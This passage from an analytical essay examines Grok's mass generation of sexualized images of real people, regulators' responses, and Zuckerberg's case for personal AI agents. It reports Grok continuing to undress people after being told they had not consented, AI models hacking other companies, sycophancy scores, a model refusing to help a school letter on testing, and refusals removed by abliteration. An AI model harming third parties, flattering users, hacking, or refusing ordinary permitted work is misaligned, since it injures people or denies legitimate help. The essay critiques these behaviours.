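These are counts of revealing pictures, and some will have been harmless. The Center counted swimwear as sexualized and, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* noted, did not assess whether people had consented. Musk, for example, apparently didn't object to a picture of himself in a bikini. The figure for children is based on 101 images, so chance alone could move it by several thousand in either direction. But even if nine in ten of the images the Times counted were harmless or welcome, Grok would still have made 180,000 others in nine days. By comparison, one of the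 largest forums for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak.

One woman replied to a picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". She had not asked Grok for anything, and she could not have avoided the harm by choosing a different assistant. The users who made the requests got what they wanted, so Grok performed very well by the standard of serving the user.

### What xAI changed

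The December framework had presented Grok's public presence on X as a safety advantage, because xAI could watch how people used it and respond rapidly. The framework is dated one day before the flood of images began. X imposed its first restriction on January 8, limiting image creation to people who pay for certain features. This greatly reduced the number of images, but paying customers could still create them.

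By January 15, X had said that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. They also found that the new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still available on Grok's website.

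The low refusal figures for Grok 4.6 do not show whether this has improved, because the model produces only text. SpaceXAI reports that it complied with none of the company's test requests concerning child sexual abuse.

### The official response

Several countries blocked Grok in January. Others opened investigations, which have moved slowly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began its case on January 12. In an October 14 update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it narrowed the case to X's duty to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. By then it had not issued even a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have the site blocked.

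The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the network (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had not decided the case by December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) noted in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk. A European ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce its existing ones, which is understandable after ten months without a decision.

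Police searched X's Paris office in February as part of an investigation that also covers Holocaust denial by Grok. Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

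Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X in November. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired article, reports their allegation that Grok's makers deliberately kept safeguards weak to attract users to a lagging product. The states cite safety guidance that told Grok to "assume good faith" and said the words "teenage" and "girl" need not mean a minor. No court has ruled on these claims. But according to Clubic, SpaceX itself estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when it prepared to sell shares to the public, so refusing to undress strangers in images would have protected the company too.

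### Censorship and the user's responsibility

Musk responded to the British investigation by saying that the UK wants to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). The power to have a whole social network blocked deserves suspicion, since X also carries a lot of lawful political argument. X's own remedy, a ban on showing any real person in revealing clothing, also rules out some satire of politicians and pictures that people want of themselves. These are reasons to write the rule carefully, but a woman who objects to a stranger's fake picture of her in her underwear isn't trying to suppress anyone's opinion.

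X also holds users responsible. A spokesperson told TechSpot that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will "suffer the same consequences as if they upload ...". In July 2026 xAI sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualize images of adults and children (24matins, *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes*, 2026). Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that xAI says he got around Grok's safeguards.

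People who make such images should be held responsible for them, but in January a short request in plain words was enough to get one, and suing users one at a time is hopeless when there are millions of images. Hartford's comparison of a model to a knife doesn't excuse xAI either. Unlike a knife maker, xAI could see what its customers were doing. It received every request, made every picture on its own machines and published the results from Grok's account.

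Assuming good faith is often sensible, because the person asking how a poison works is usually a student or a novelist. It does not help with a request to undress a woman in a photograph, where the only charitable assumption is that she consented. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok kept producing sexualized images even when users told it that the people in them had not consented.

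## Mark Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg makes a more ambitious case for assistants that serve their users than Hartford or Musk does. Through Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, he wants to give billions of people an AI that helps them pursue their own goals. He argues that if everyone has one, people will keep one another in check, and society will be safer than if a few companies decide what AI may do.

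Zuckerberg first described the idea on July 30, 2025, in Meta's short letter *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, was "now in sight", and that the open question was what to direct it towards. He accused unnamed rivals of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead offer everyone a personal superintelligence that knows them well and helps them pursue what they value, such as making something or being a better friend.

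The letter contains nothing about refusals. Zuckerberg was guarded about letting people download the AI and run it themselves, and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". SiliconANGLE (2025) took this to mean that he would keep superintelligence proprietary. Meta's Llama models had been open-weight, but its next model, Muse Spark, was closed when it came out in April 2026, as *Life After Llama* recounts.

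### An agent that shares its user's values

On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg developed the letter's general idea into a position on alignment in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that most AI companies use alignment to enforce a centralized set of values, whereas Meta wants agents (assistants that also act for their users, for example by ordering groceries) to share "a person's goals and values, not our company's". He adds that there are "important legal and safety boundaries", but doesn't say where they lie.

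Zuckerberg's one example of the problem is a "leading model" that refused to help draft a school's letter to prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. He doesn't identify the model's developer, as PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, pointed out, and there seems to be no public record of the refusal. So outsiders can't check what the letter was meant to tell parents, or whether anyone had trained the model to object to such testing.

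The story is believable, since the Oversight Board found many refusals of lawful political requests in tests that included Meta's own models. If it happened as Zuckerberg tells it, the model was wrong, because a school may test its pupils and tell parents so. But OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably call it a mistake too, given what they have written about needless refusals. The example is a good reason for assistants to refuse less, but it doesn't help decide what an agent should do when its user's goal would hurt someone.

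In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026), Roy Austin, formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, asks what happens if people value bullying, harassment and misinformation, or want a strategy for oppressing a whole community. The safety boundaries might rule out some of this, but Zuckerberg's main answer is that everyone else will have an agent too.

### Why Zuckerberg trusts a balance of power

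Like Hartford, Zuckerberg starts from the fact that people disagree about important tradeoffs. No technology can match everyone's opposing interests and values at once, so a single superintelligence would have to put some values ahead of others and could not be good to everybody. *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) quoted him in July calling this "literally impossible". He also thinks history gives little reason to hope that an absolute power will be kind.

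Zuckerberg concludes that companies should distribute superintelligence widely, so that each person has an agent aligned with their own goals. People with competing interests would then check one another, as they do in markets and democracies, and would also check businesses and governments. On this view, safety depends much more on that balance of power than on a company's rules about what its model may do.

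Zuckerberg's starting point is true, but it isn't enough to show that each person should have their own agent. A judge can't please both sides in a lawsuit, but that is no reason to give each side its own judge. An assistant can decline to help with a fraud without being good to everyone. A personal agent also faces conflicts of values. When a landlord asks his agent for a way to keep a tenant's deposit, the agent can weigh the tenant's interests or ignore them, and ignoring them also puts one person's values ahead of another's.

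Zuckerberg illustrates the benefits of balance with the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, they would have an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer and more efficient than they are today, when one side often has much better representation. He had already used the example in a July op-ed for The Wall Street Journal, and Gazetteer SF's *Asshole shrugged* mocked it as fit for a high school debate.

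The example is a serious one, because many tenants face a landlord's lawyer without having one of their own, and a good free one would help them a great deal. But equally matched lawyers produce fair results only because of the rest of the court process. The tenant has to be told about the case, a judge who works for neither side decides it under rules that bind both, and an appeal can correct a mistake.

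Lawyers also have duties to people other than their clients. They may not knowingly offer false evidence or help a client commit a crime. If two superintelligent lawyers shared their clients' goals and had no such duties, the trial could come down to which one forged more convincing evidence. So the example supports giving everyone an agent, but one that sometimes refuses its user.

The lawyers might not be equal, either. Meta plans to offer free versions and to sell additional computing power through an auction, which Zuckerberg says will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price. Brandtzaeg (2026) objects in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that auctions allocate resources by purchasing power, not need. A landlord with 500 apartments can outbid a tenant. Access will most likely be broad but unequal. PPC Land observed that Zuckerberg leaves out this middle case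 when he compares a world where one person has superintelligence with a world where everyone does.

### People whom the balance doesn't protect

Some people will have no agent. Austin points out that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and that a third of the world has no internet access. Other people's agents can still affect them, for example by writing the script for a fraudulent phone call. This is a reason to extend access, as Zuckerberg could reply, but a free agent won't do much for a small child or someone with advanced dementia.

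Having an agent may not be enough to protect someone from another person's agent. The woman whose former boyfriend is trying to find her doesn't know about his search. Her agent might get her address removed from public listings in advance, which would help, but his agent only has to find it once. When X users asked Grok to undress women in photographs, the women's own access to Grok did nothing to protect them.

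404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500 Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* criticizes Zuckerberg for not considering that some people would use their agents for harm. This is too harsh, because his essay has a section on misuse. There, he says he wants the people who keep bad actors in check, such as the police and the military, to always have more power and resources than the bad actors. With AI, he expects this to mean more computing power and sometimes better models.

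He also wants AI companies to help law enforcement identify people who misuse their systems. Yet he promises a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see what someone asks. Privacy is worth having, particularly for an agent that knows about its user's health and finances. But Meta can't report requests it can't see, so in private mode the model's refusals would be among the few protections left for other people.

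Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology. He calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is. He writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He wants companies to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He says "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples emerge. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, he also used the July op-ed to ask governments and other institutions to coordinate on deploying advanced models responsibly.

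Controlling materials is sensible, since instructions are useless without them. Waiting for examples of harm is much less sensible when the first one could be an epidemic. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would deal with an engineered pandemic or another catastrophe that leaves no chance to learn and try again.

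Zuckerberg's comparison with cybersecurity works better for hacking than for disease, because defenders can use the same AI to find and fix a software flaw before anyone exploits it. People can't protect their bodies from a disease that quickly. Millions of agents might help develop a vaccine, but perhaps only after many people had died. Brandtzaeg adds that pandemics and climate change require collective decisions, and that giving each person a more powerful assistant isn't enough to reach them.

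### Whether people would control their agents

All of this assumes that agents will do what their users want. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to pause advanced AI development, doubts that they will. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Aguirre pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked "what on Earth makes Meta think they — or anyone — could control" a system far smarter than people.

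Zuckerberg addresses this risk in his essay. He proposes that many agents with different goals, ideally from several companies with different values, should check any that go wrong. He also wants the significant majority of computing power to serve people's goals, so that a self-improving AI can't outgrow everything else. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he says that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks others discuss.

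Models from different companies could catch some of one another's failures. But billions of copies of the same Meta model would share the same faults, however many people owned one, and might fail in the same way at the same time. A balance between people therefore does not by itself create a balance between AI systems. Zuckerberg's own proposal for several companies with different values comes closer, although it relies on each company choosing values for its models.

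### Whether popularity proves alignment

Zuckerberg also expects the market to keep agents serving their users. He argues that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests, and won't adopt one they don't trust. So once billions of people are using and scrutinizing personal agents, he concludes, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

People do abandon products that let them down, but only if they notice the problem. Grok 4's users had to read its list of searches to discover that it was looking up Musk's opinions. Meta's own history is also a counterexample. Its products have billions of users, even though a New Mexico jury concluded that Meta had deceived people about how safe those products were and had helped make the sexual exploitation of minors possible. Brandtzaeg notes that a judge in the case ordered Meta to pay $567 million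 only days before the essay appeared.

An agent can also become popular through sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, so Meta's users might not object to it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) includes an internal sycophancy test. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 49.2, an apparent improvement on its predecessor's 57.9 (lower is presumably better). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.6.

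Even if popularity did prove that agents serve their users, it would not show how those agents affect other people. For example, an agent that was very good at defrauding pensioners would be very popular with fraudsters.

In a September post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) described a second incentive, one more relevant to third parties. He wrote that AI companies "face significant liability if their models cause harm", so they have a strong reason to prevent it. He added that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Liability can make a company careful, at least when victims can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay for it. But it protects third parties by giving the company a reason to restrict its model, and the balance of power was supposed to make that kind of protection less important.

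### Meta's own power

Matt Lane (2026) of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that usually opposes Meta, agrees with Zuckerberg that everyone needs access to capable open-source AI. He says people will need systems they can examine to defend themselves against AI that manipulates and cheats them. But he considers the essay self-serving. He suspects Meta of copying Google's Android strategy, which was to win the market with free phone software and then add parts that Google controls. If everyone who uses AI runs a system designed by Meta, he says, "we will have lost", even if the system is fully open.

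Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralized AI for decades, shares Zuckerberg's stated goal but disputes the plan. According to Shimabukuro (2026), a round-up of reactions written with Claude's help, Goertzel distinguishes a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system. He calls the arrangement "home ownership in a company town" because, if every agent runs on Meta's infrastructure and under Meta's licenses, Meta distributes access but keeps the power.

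Zuckerberg will find this hard to answer, because he warns against leaving superintelligence to a few companies, and Meta would be one of them. Two of his promises help a little. Meta's independent directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them, since he doesn't think he should decide alone. Meta will also publish some open models again, and anyone who runs one at home can keep using it without Meta's permission. But home computers can run only fairly small models, so the most capable agents would probably stay in large data centers.

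The essay also doesn't discuss advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising". Fortune (2025) had already said that the original letter suited a company that builds products to keep people engaged and sell more ads.

The omission matters because an agent might also serve advertisers at its user's expense. Zuckerberg writes that his agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends and orders the ingredients. If a flour company could pay to have its flour included, the agent would be working partly for that company, and most users would never notice. Austin argues that the public should not trust an assistant that advertisers can pay to steer.

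Meta hasn't said that it will sell such recommendations, and we can't infer that it will from what the essay leaves out. Meta's private mode would improve on its current assistant because, as Axios noted, the company's policies let it train on nearly every conversation, although it recently added an incognito mode. But Meta could keep conversations private and still sell recommendations. Since it promises to serve its users' goals instead of its own, it should explain how it will pay for billions of free agents.

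### What Meta's models refuse

Meta's current practice is more restrictive than the essay's language suggests. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says the first Muse Spark probably reached the company's "high risk" category for chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta released it after adding several layers of protection, including refusals. By July 2026 the company could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was also high risk for hacking. It designed that model's protections to refuse a broad range of requests for help with attacks, and Meta's own content policy sets out what else the model may not produce.

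The evaluation report compares the results with those of three rivals:

| Test (all figures in %) | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazardous biology requests refused | 97.7 | 69.2 | 94.9 | 57.7 |
| Hacking misuse attempts that succeeded | 2.8 | 39.1 | 42.5 | 31.6 |
| Harmless requests refused in the hacking test | 5.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Harmless requests refused on OR-Bench | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

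Zuckerberg argues that giving people cybersecurity capabilities helps secure the many systems that get little attention, and that restricting capabilities leads towards centralization. But in Meta's own comparison of four models, its model, Muse Spark, refused more hacking requests than any of the others, and also more harmless ones. Other companies may draw the line between harmful and harmless requests differently, but someone trying to secure a small clinic's server would have had more reason to complain about Muse Spark than about its rivals.

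This is consistent with Zuckerberg's position, because he allows for legal and safety boundaries. But it means he disagrees with OpenAI and Anthropic less than he implies when he accuses others of "enforcing a centralized dogma". Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their models refuse some requests for the sake of third parties, and none of them defends refusing to help a school because it gives standardized tests.

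Refusals offer less protection once people can download a model and abliterate it. On the day the essay was published, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, and said it would release the weights of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta has long attached rules to its open models. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for instance, forbids using the model to break the law or violate others' rights, including through terrorism or the exploitation of children.

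Meta can't enforce such rules on a private computer, so, as with Hartford's models, other people's safety depends on users taking responsibility for what they do.
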